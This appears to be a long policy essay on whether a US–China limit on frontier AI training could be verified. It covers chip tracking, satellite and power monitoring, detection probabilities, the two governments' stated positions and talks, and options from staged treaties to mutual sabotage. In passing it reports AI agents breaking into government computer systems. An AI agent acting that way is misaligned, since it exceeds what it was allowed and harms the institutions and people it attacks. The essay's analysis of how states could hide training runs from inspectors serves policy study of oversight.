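| Source of evidence | Ready to use? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Mostly | Often show who owns a chip but not where it is |
| Satellite images | For data centres above about 10 MW | Smaller ones look like ordinary buildings |
| Electricity records | Where power companies cooperate | Many businesses use as much power as a small cluster |
| Physical inspections | Yes | Cover only the sites a state opens |
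| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Depend on insiders' willingness to talk |
| Network taps and electrical sensors | Designs and early prototypes | Cover only declared chips |
| Security features inside chips | In part | A rival may have designed or tampered with the chip |

Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. The exception was one version of the reporting devices that Aarne and Petrie describe. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around checks built into or attached to chips until research has made substantial progress.

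*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that checking AI work in data centres appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware in the data centres and build a jointly verified centre like the one Harack suggests. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, developers had mostly agreed by 2026 on what a minimal working system should contain but were still finishing their technical publications.

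These estimates mostly come from people who develop the technology or want governments to fund it, and they depend on work proceeding quickly. They are also for when a system could exist, which may be well before two hostile governments trust it. Better intelligence gathering could reduce the need for that trust, and the Institute for Progress recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' help.

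### Why detection may get harder

Inspectors may have to find smaller and smaller projects while engineers are still developing these tools. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model that takes 320,000 chips to train today would take about 12,000 in three years, close to the limit of satellite detection, and about 1,300 in five. Governments could lower the cap to keep up, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Astral Codex Ten says that verifiable agreements would become impossible once someone could train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns.

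An agreement might slow this trend by restricting research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so interviews and intelligence gathering could cover many of them. But developing a new training method may take only a few researchers and a modest number of chips, so it would leave less evidence than a large training run.

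The draft treaty separately caps training after the initial run at 10^23 FLOP, which 32 chips could reach in 90 days. Neither satellites nor power companies could identify a cluster that small. Inspectors would have to rely on controlling the original models and on information from people who knew about the work.

### Several weak methods together

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which they describe as largely independent: security features in chips, network taps, electrical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently had only a 25% chance of revealing a violation in time, the chance that all six would fail to reveal it would be 0.75⁶, or about 18%, leaving about an 82% chance that at least one would succeed.

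That result depends on the layers failing independently. If the training takes place in an undeclared cluster, the first three layers have nothing to monitor. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence still give a combined 58% chance of finding the run, if they fail independently of one another.

The three layers of detection might not work independently, because all three can depend on whether insiders talk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone involved is completely loyal, in which case no layer works. Otherwise, each layer has an independent 50% chance of working. Each still works 25% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 44%. If the three always succeed or fail together, that chance is 25%, the same as for a single layer and below the 32% needed for deterrence in Gan's baseline.

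A government deciding how far to trust such a system should therefore ask what could defeat several layers at once. A seventh layer that relied on the same insiders would add little. Satellite images or chip sales records might add more, even if they were less likely to reveal a secret training run on their own, because they do not depend on anyone's loyalty.

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. The 10^25 FLOP run, which uses 3,200 chips for three months, only just falls within that range, and a 10^24 FLOP run falls outside it. They also say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. For now, any overall probability of detection, including the 25% in this example, is a judgement.

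Detection also becomes more likely the longer a secret project lasts. If all sources together have a 5% chance of revealing it in any month, they have a 14% chance during a three-month training run. If the state also spends a year acquiring chips and preparing the site, the chance over the whole 15 months is 54%. A state that had its chips in place before the agreement began would avoid much of that risk, so an accurate count of chips at the start is especially valuable.

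### The cost of false alarms

Unlike the inspectors in Gan's model, real monitoring systems raise false alarms. Kimpson's sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 triggered alarms at that rate, there would be about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to measure the rate well, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. Even at the lowest rate, the data centre would produce thousands a day.

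Inspectors could ignore most false alarms by responding only when many chips trigger alarms at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be triggering one at any moment, whereas an illegal run could set off 3,200 alarms together. This works only if the false alarms are unrelated. If the operator began using a new model whose electrical pattern the sensors had never recorded, thousands of chips might trigger false alarms at the same time.

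The search for hidden data centres has a similar problem. Suppose analysts examine 5,000 buildings, one of which contains an illegal cluster, using a test that catches 90% of such clusters and wrongly flags 2% of innocent buildings. They would flag about 100 innocent buildings, so a flagged building would have less than a 1% chance of containing the cluster. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flagged the building, the chance would rise to 29%, and a third flag would raise it to 95%. But requiring all three flags would reduce the chance of finding the cluster from 90% to 73%, because any of the tests could miss it.

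Governments would face the same choice when deciding how much evidence justifies an accusation. Suppose each of the six independent layers has a 25% chance of catching a real violation and a 5% chance each year of reporting one that did not happen:

| Evidence required | Real violation caught | False accusation in one year | False accusation in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report from one layer | 82% | 26% | 79% |
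| Reports from two layers | 47% | 3% | 15% |

If a single report were enough for either country to resume training, the agreement would probably collapse within five years even if both complied. Requiring two reports would make it much more stable but would let more than half of real violations through. Governments could instead use one report to demand an inspection and wait for further evidence before making an accusation. They would also need a rule for states that refused inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume such a state guilty, or that the agreement could make refusal a violation. Either rule would also count against an honest state that refused in order to protect unrelated secrets.

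## What the United States and China have said and done

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other a binding limit on frontier training. Doubts about detecting cheating can explain this only if the governments have wanted a limit and held back. Their speeches, trade rules and talks since 2025 give some evidence of their reasons, although officials tailor their public statements to an audience.

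### The American position

The Trump administration has opposed international rules for AI from the start. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In September 2026, just after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Kratsios was objecting to a world regulator, which is compatible with a treaty between two states. Trump's position in November is harder to reconcile with such a treaty. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports.

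Trump usually justifies this position by the race with China. In December 2025 he said that AI could have only one winner (TASS, *Золотой купол" будет лишен смысла, если ИИ КНР сможет обойти его*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, would be pointless if Chinese AI could get round it. In August 2026 Trump was still saying that whoever wins the AI race wins (Dincel 2026, *Trump says 'can't let China beat us' at AI, crypto*).

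Trump gave CBS an interview that November, on the Friday after his party lost both houses of Congress (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He said he could accept guardrails as long as they did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he claimed had none (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). China does regulate AI. Since 2023, for example, companies have needed a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, though this does not limit the size of a training run.

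Trump's "second position" remark was about American regulation, not Chinese cheating. If only one country restrains itself, its rival can overtake it without breaking any promise. The remark is therefore little evidence of how he would respond to a limit that bound both countries.

Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026) summarises the rest of what Trump said about AI. He put China about a year behind the United States, somewhat more than the four to nine months that most measurements suggest. He thought the winner would have enormous power and that losing would mean giving up a large source of revenue. He also thought the warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. When the interviewer asked whether competition with China justified accepting the risks, he replied that China would develop the technology anyway. The interview thus supports at least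 four explanations of American policy.

Bessent was more diplomatic in a speech in New York on 10 November, before he left for China. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences but work together to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Each side would learn something about the other's methods from these exchanges, without any restriction on what either may train.

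The United States tries unilaterally to limit China's computing power through export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, but it has not applied these controls consistently. NDTV Profit's *Chinese Tech 'Piggybacking' From US, Says Treasury Secretary Bessent* reports that in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. By late 2026 the government was also allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip, under licence.

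### The Chinese position

China calls for international governance of AI far more often than the United States does. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and Xi has since called for a governance framework that includes the Global South. The Chinese proposals concern common standards, safety and access for poorer countries, and would not cap training runs. Beijing also risked little by making them, since Washington was almost certain to refuse. In Kydd's terms they are weak signals, because a government seeking security and a government seeking dominance could both make them. Soviet delegates sent a similarly weak signal when they argued for years for lower whaling limits while their own fleets ignored the existing ones.

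In September 2026, Beijing responded to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the AI industry to slow down. Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on the pace of development, but also to keep China behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad.

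Two days later a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a slowdown. The state-run *Global Times* more bluntly called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The Commerce Ministry, answering a separate American complaint about distillation, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI.

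These replies reflect a suspicion that a slowdown would lock in the American lead. Grieco's formula shows why the chip controls matter so much to that suspicion. Suppose a slowdown makes each country 3 points safer, but the tighter controls that come with it reduce China's gain by 2 points and increase the United States' by 1. China then gains 1 and the United States gains 4, so China should refuse if its sensitivity to the gap, k, is above one third. Without the tighter controls, each would gain 3 and there would be no gap. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expresses the Chinese concern in the Los Angeles Times by asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power.

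But Amodei is a private citizen and his terms were openly unequal, so Beijing's hostility to them does not show how it would respond if the US government offered an equal freeze or an end to the controls.

### What the two governments agreed

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first talks on AI in September 2026, alongside trade negotiations. China officially described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*), terms that diplomats use for most meetings.

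Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 September. According to the White House fact sheet, they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement as almost the same, except that it refers to artificial intelligence where the Americans use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

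The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done to an Australian government health portal. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such events.

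An incident channel could reduce one danger of a race. If a runaway AI agent attacked a country's hospitals or power stations, the government might otherwise assume that its rival had ordered the attack. But the channel would carry only what each side chose to report, so it would not reveal either country's secret training runs to the other.

The Chinese agenda for the next round was somewhat more ambitious. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by Chinese state media, listed three aims: common definitions of serious risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role for other countries. According to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account wanted the reporting rules to include deadlines and consequences for failing to report. This concern was about compliance with a duty to give warnings rather than with a limit on development.

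The date of this round stayed vague for weeks. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked when the dialogue would meet, referred the reporter to the responsible department. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later said that both sides had confirmed 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece dated 24 November, described the meeting as still to come and suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It remains unclear whether the round took place and, if so, what resulted.

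Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI "under human control", without mentioning the armed forces.

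In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put the agreement in writing. The unwritten Shenzhen understanding covers far more kinds of military action, but a state could much more easily deny having made it. On the day they reached it, Trump and Xi did issue a written declaration with Vladimir Putin on strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. In an interview described in the same Romanian report, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards on AI. Asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions.

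None of these agreements limits development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

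### Five explanations

Each common explanation for the absence of a limit predicts different conduct:

| Main motive | What the government should do |
|---|---|
| Fear of cheating | Show interest in a limit, then argue about inspections |
| Fear of unequal gains | Reject terms that favour its rival, but accept terms that protect its own position |
| Wish to win outright | Refuse even an equal limit that inspectors could verify perfectly, and deny its rival useful technology |
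| Commercial interest | Resist limits that cost its companies money, and sell to its rival where that pays |
| Disbelief in the danger | Accept cheap precautions, and see no reason to pay for more |

Governments that fear cheating tend to argue over inspections, as Khrushchev and the Americans did over whether to allow three or seven a year. The United States and China have had no such public dispute over AI. Neither has said what limit it would accept if inspectors could verify it, or blamed the absence of a limit on poor verification.

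They have grounds for distrust. In September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to copy American models, and allegations of chip smuggling were circulating before the Shenzhen summit. Officials who felt sure that a rival would cheat might never propose a limit, so their fear would not show up in the negotiations. Trump's remark that China will build the technology anyway could reflect that kind of certainty, but it could equally describe a China that has promised nothing, and public statements don't settle which reading is right.

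Fear of unequal gains explains China's conduct better than that of the United States. Chinese officials and state media object mainly to the combination of restraint with chip controls, and they have welcomed talks that do not weaken China's position. Trump's worry about coming second also sounds like a concern with relative gains, but a government that expects to keep a one-year lead should find a freeze attractive because it would preserve that lead. Washington has not proposed one. It may expect to pull further ahead, assume that China would refuse or cheat, or see too little danger to make a freeze worthwhile.

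Trump's talk of a single winner suggests that he simply wants to win, and the United States has offered no freeze, which is consistent with that. But a frightened leader might use the same words. Bessent's remark about the missile shield, for example, came from worry that Chinese AI would leave America exposed, though Beijing could reasonably see the shield itself as a threat to its nuclear deterrent. A government determined to win would probably not sell its rival advanced chips either, yet Washington has licensed the H200. The sales weaken the explanation that Trump simply wants to win, but they don't refute it, because American officials have defended some chip sales as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

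Chinese officials do not talk publicly about winning the AI race. Their silence is poor evidence about their aims, because a government that is behind and hopes to overtake its rival has good reason not to say so.

Commercial interest most easily explains the chip sales. The US government takes 15% of the revenue, and Trump has repeatedly described data centres as a source of income. China's Commerce Ministry similarly defends distillation, which helps Chinese companies sell capable models cheaply. Yet both governments accept commercial losses for security. The American controls cost Nvidia sales, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips. Commercial interest may therefore explain the exceptions to American policy better than the policy itself.

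Much of what Washington has done is consistent with disbelief in the danger. A government that worried about accidents but not about catastrophe might accept an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods. In September Trump told an audience by telephone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. By late November, after agents had broken into government systems and voters had punished his party, he was saying that he was very concerned about the technology and that "we have to be careful", though he still called it "almost completely good". Nobody outside the White House can tell whether his views had changed or only what he said in public.

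In public, Chinese officials take the danger more seriously than American officials do. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Xi speaks of human control. But Beijing has not offered to slow its own development either, so its officials may believe the risks are real but smaller than the risk of staying behind. They may also be hiding how worried they are, to protect their bargaining position.

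Disbelief also makes cheating a bigger obstacle in Gan's model. If a government thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% however many countries race, and the rest of the baseline is unchanged, joint restraint is still worth 2.5 to it, but the value of racing alone rises from 3.2 to 3.7 and that of an open race from 1.0 to 1.9. Deterring cheating then requires a 67% chance of timely discovery, up from 32%. The agreement is worth only 0.6 more than a race, all of it in saved development costs, and spending all of that on monitoring would catch only 23% of violations in time.

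Two governments that both held this view would never reach the question of inspections, because neither would think a limit was worth the effort of verifying it. Washington has behaved roughly this way. Beijing seems to have behaved more like a government that would first want to know what would happen to the chip controls.

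## Whether binding limits must wait for better verification

Neither government has offered a limit, but researchers and company leaders have begun to argue about whether an agreement or better verification should come first. Some want reliable inspection tools before any government signs. Others would sign soon, either relying on chip tracking, inspectors and each country's own intelligence or starting with easily checked limits and tightening them later. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would do without a verified limit and let rivals sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Few people hold any of these positions in pure form.

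### How much verification is enough

Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, gave the best-known answer in 1988, when the Senate was considering the INF Treaty. He told senators that verification is effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the other side any benefit. By that standard, inspectors can miss a few hidden missiles as long as they would detect a militarily significant number in time.

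Nitze's standard makes speed as important as accuracy. Suppose a secret AI project would give its owner a decisive lead 12 months after it began. If the honest state needs three months to agree that the evidence is good enough and two more to restart its own training, a discovery helps only if it comes in the first seven months. With a 5% chance of discovery each month, the chance of discovery is 46% over the whole year but 30% over the first seven months, just below the 32% needed to deter cheating in the baseline of Gan's model.

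The significance of a violation is harder to judge for an AI limit than for a missile limit. Officers could estimate what 50 extra missiles would do in a war, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. A cautious government would therefore treat even a modest secret training run as significant and demand much better inspection than Nitze's standard seems to require.

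### Two treaties shaped by what each side could see

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory. American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test in 1949. Within days of the treaty taking effect, the United States launched the first two Vela satellites to watch for explosions in space. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides disagreed over on-site inspections.

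The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the development of new weapons. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Better seismographs later made a wider ban possible, but they did not make governments want one. A 1974 treaty only limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and governments did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996. The US Senate rejected that ban in 1999, and it has never taken effect.

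SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. The agreement did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count. Both countries then put more warheads on their missiles, so their arsenals grew under the freeze.

An AI agreement on this pattern would limit the number of chips and the size of data centres, and forbid either side from disguising them. It could start without inspectors examining any code. Competition would move to training methods, as it had moved to warheads. This shift could do more damage to an AI agreement, because better training methods also reduce the number of chips a violator has to hide. Agreeing to limits that no one can verify is also dangerous, as the Biological Weapons Convention showed.

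### Tools before treaties

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues urged the US government to speed up verification work so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements later. They were unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they looked for steps that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small. A government that pays for verification research can still decide not to sign an agreement. Their full report for the Institute for Progress recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly.

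Some proposals for a pause require verification. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes one that Anthropic suggested, in which leading companies in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification. The analysis concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part.

The best argument for waiting is that an honest state could lose far more from a bad agreement than from no agreement. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint is worth 3, an open race 1 and being deceived 0. The table shows how likely cheating can be before an honest state does better by refusing to sign, assuming that both sides race if inspectors discover the cheating in time. The lower row values being deceived at −20, for a government that expects a secret lead to be permanent.

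| Value of being deceived | No violations found in time | Half found in time | 90% found in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| −20 | 9% | 16% | 49% |

If the loss is small, the state can sign even if inspection is poor and it barely trusts its rival. If the loss is permanent, it should refuse unless it is almost sure its rival will comply or inspection is very good. Better inspection would also make the rival less likely to cheat, so the table understates the value of inspection.

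Fist and colleagues, who would wait for better verification, also want to extend the American lead in the meantime, to buy time for managing the risks and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. China could reasonably conclude that the United States was using the unfinished verification tools as an excuse to pull ahead. It might then be less willing to help test them, and tools that only the United States had tested would not reassure China.

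### Signing now

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a proposal to sign now. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they also describe a gradual route because the political will is missing. The treaty supplements satellites and spies with checks on the ground. Intelligence and police agencies would help locate existing chips, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to large clusters until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices to replace some of the visits. Scher and Thiergart had argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

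The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to establish what a model was for, which they could not do. The low cap of 10^24 FLOP also gives some protection against small violations. In a 2026 version of the paper, Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. Anyone can already download these models, and the draft would preserve access to existing AI. A secret run slightly above the cap might therefore give a violator little that its rival did not already have. This protection would shrink as training methods improved, and a cap above the present frontier would not provide it.

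When a credible concern arises, the draft allows for a challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspicious site within 24 hours. But an Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modelled, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it.

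MIRI's governance team, in a post about countries outside the agreement, describes a response to violations that would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A state that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still face these measures if it then raced for superintelligence. The drafters think superintelligence built by anyone could kill everyone, so they do not want an honest state to respond to a violation by resuming its own training.

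These penalties are plausible against a small country that depends on imported chips. But nobody could seize data centres in the United States or China without risking war, and a major power that had decided to leave the agreement would be unlikely to help dismantle its own. MIRI's examples are not very reassuring either, because sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and other countries had to sabotage Iran's programme repeatedly.

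Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race more dangerous. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% instead of 10% could accept all their technical claims and still reject the agreement.

### Limits in stages

A staged agreement would first limit what states can already check. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. Even if the full treaty never followed, a register of chips and a channel for questions about suspicious sites would make later talks easier.

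Some early limits would need only simple checks. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange while training a big model. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment, but not to any code. A declared data centre could then keep serving customers but could not secretly switch to a large training run. The method would not detect hidden clusters, and 128 chips could still carry out smaller runs.

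The most detailed staged proposal is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, the post that announced it, call it a recommendation and not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the timetable:

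| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause work on new models but keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | AI advances in steps, up to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | That level becomes a ceiling while researchers learn to make AI reliably honest and to test that it is |
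| From 2040 | Governments relax the limits and allow superintelligence, with continued checks |

During the pause Gan describes, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. By the plan's estimate, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to build. The 2029 deal is three years away, so there would be enough time if someone started soon.

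Plan A would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would reduce the harm from inspections, because inspectors could not steal training methods that were already public. It would also let outsiders spot dangerous lines of work, an advantage that Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* stresses. But the owner of a hidden cluster could read the same research. The leading country would have to give up the most, including much of its lead at the outset, and its government currently has the least reason to accept the plan.

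The AI Futures Project also expects verification to become harder eventually. A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), says the group assumes it will be about ten years before someone could assemble enough computing power without leaving a trace. One possible route is to link ordinary phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the plan estimates training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. Not even the Chinese government could secretly enlist that many, but the danger would grow if factories made far more of them.

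According to Astral Codex Ten, the American government in the scenario makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when doing so benefits them. The plan's success in the scenario is therefore no evidence about how likely an American government is to follow it.

Amodei (2026) proposes three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators, from organisations such as the American non-profit METR, the same continuing access as employees to check how they train their models and whether they keep their safety promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei says the steps need not follow strictly in that order, and he committed Anthropic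 to the first immediately.

Embedded evaluators would see much more than a visitor who counts chips, and banks already work with supervisors in their offices. But an American evaluator who vouches for an American company may not convince the Chinese government, and Chinese evaluators with employee-like access would be well placed to copy the company's methods. The proposal could solve much of the verification problem between American companies but do very little to solve it between the two governments.

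Amodei's terms limit how long democracies could slow down alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work but insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he accepts the American lead as a constraint. Most estimates put that lead at four to nine months, less than the year or two he wants. He would extend it with tighter export controls, but those controls make Beijing suspicious of any slowdown.

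Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposed American legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. A treaty could adopt such a limit, but inspectors would have to judge how much of the research people were still doing, which is much harder than counting chips.

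### Sabotage in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence if it could prevent this. A threatened power would begin with spying and covert damage to training runs, then turn to cyberattacks, and strike data centres as a last resort. Each power would know this and hold back from trying to build superintelligence. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading AI powers' position.

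This kind of deterrence needs no treaty, inspectors or trust, and it could restrain countries that would never sign. It also gives the honest state an alternative to catching up, because that state could stop a secret project before it produced anything. Data centres are large, depend on outside power and cooling, and are easier to damage than missile silos.

But a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found. Suppose sabotage works 60% of the time once a project is found. A rival with a 90% chance of finding a large, obvious project then has a 54% chance of stopping it. For a hidden cluster that the rival has only a 25% chance of finding, the chance falls to 15%. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of a timely response is above one in three. The threat of sabotage would therefore deter the obvious project but not the hidden one, which is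 the kind that most worries a state considering a treaty.

The threat also gives each side a reason to bury, disperse or conceal its data centres, which would weaken satellite monitoring. Deterrence requires both sides to know what is forbidden. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progresses in small steps, so two governments could easily disagree about which training run went too far. A state that attacked too early might start a war over a commercial model, while one that waited for certainty might be too late to stop its rival.

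Sabotage may only delay a determined government. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. A delay of a few months could be valuable in AI if the attacker used it well, but each new attack would risk retaliation from a nuclear-armed rival.

Sabotage could help enforce a treaty instead of replacing it. MIRI's escalating penalties include sabotage, and Plan A deliberately creates what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The treaty would define violations, and its inspectors would help find them. States would then know which violations could lead to sabotage, although carrying it out would be no safer.

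### What waiting gains and loses

The earlier payoffs also show when delay is worthwhile. Suppose that inspectors would find half of violations in time if governments signed today and 90% if they waited two years, and that the chance of cheating is 25%. If an honest state's payoff from being deceived is −20, signing today is worth about −0.1 to it, less than the 1 it gets from an open race. It should wait, because signing today is worse for it than having no agreement. If its payoff from being deceived is 0, signing today is worth about 2.4 and signing in two years about 2.5. A 7% chance of losing the opportunity to sign would cancel that small gain.

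This calculation leaves out the danger of racing in the meantime, which could be hard to reverse for a reason Scher and colleagues give. A limit on training works only if governments agree to it before anyone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards they would also have to control every copy of that model and everyone who could run one. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so verification tools designed for today's problem might arrive too late.

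Delay also gives governments more time to hide chips and facilities. Scher and colleagues think governments probably don't run large secret AI facilities yet, but may build them as they come to see how much AI matters. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and 1.5% always escaped tracking, the number unaccounted for would grow from about 300,000 to 1.2 million in two years. Tracking new chips from the factory would prevent most of that growth without requiring either country to accept a cap first.

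Once new chips are under control, hidden stocks shrink as chips wear out, which helps inspectors somewhat. But if a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year while training methods became three times as efficient, after one year the remaining chips could train models that would have required 2.7 times the original stock with the old methods. Only restrictions on research would reverse this trend, and research is harder to monitor than chips.

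Gan's shrinking response window is a limited argument against waiting for better verification, because the model assumes that the frontier of AI development stays fixed. If both countries race while they wait for better tools, the frontier advances too, so the model's table of months does not measure the harm done by delay. Waiting does clearly harm an agreement with a fixed cap, because the cap becomes harder to enforce as training methods improve.

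It is uncertain whether anyone would build the tools without a commitment to use them. The history of seismology suggests that serious negotiations can be enough. After experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to monitor a test ban, the American government spent heavily on detecting underground explosions, years before there was a treaty. By contrast, the scanner at the Soviet missile factory began operating in 1990, more than two years after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

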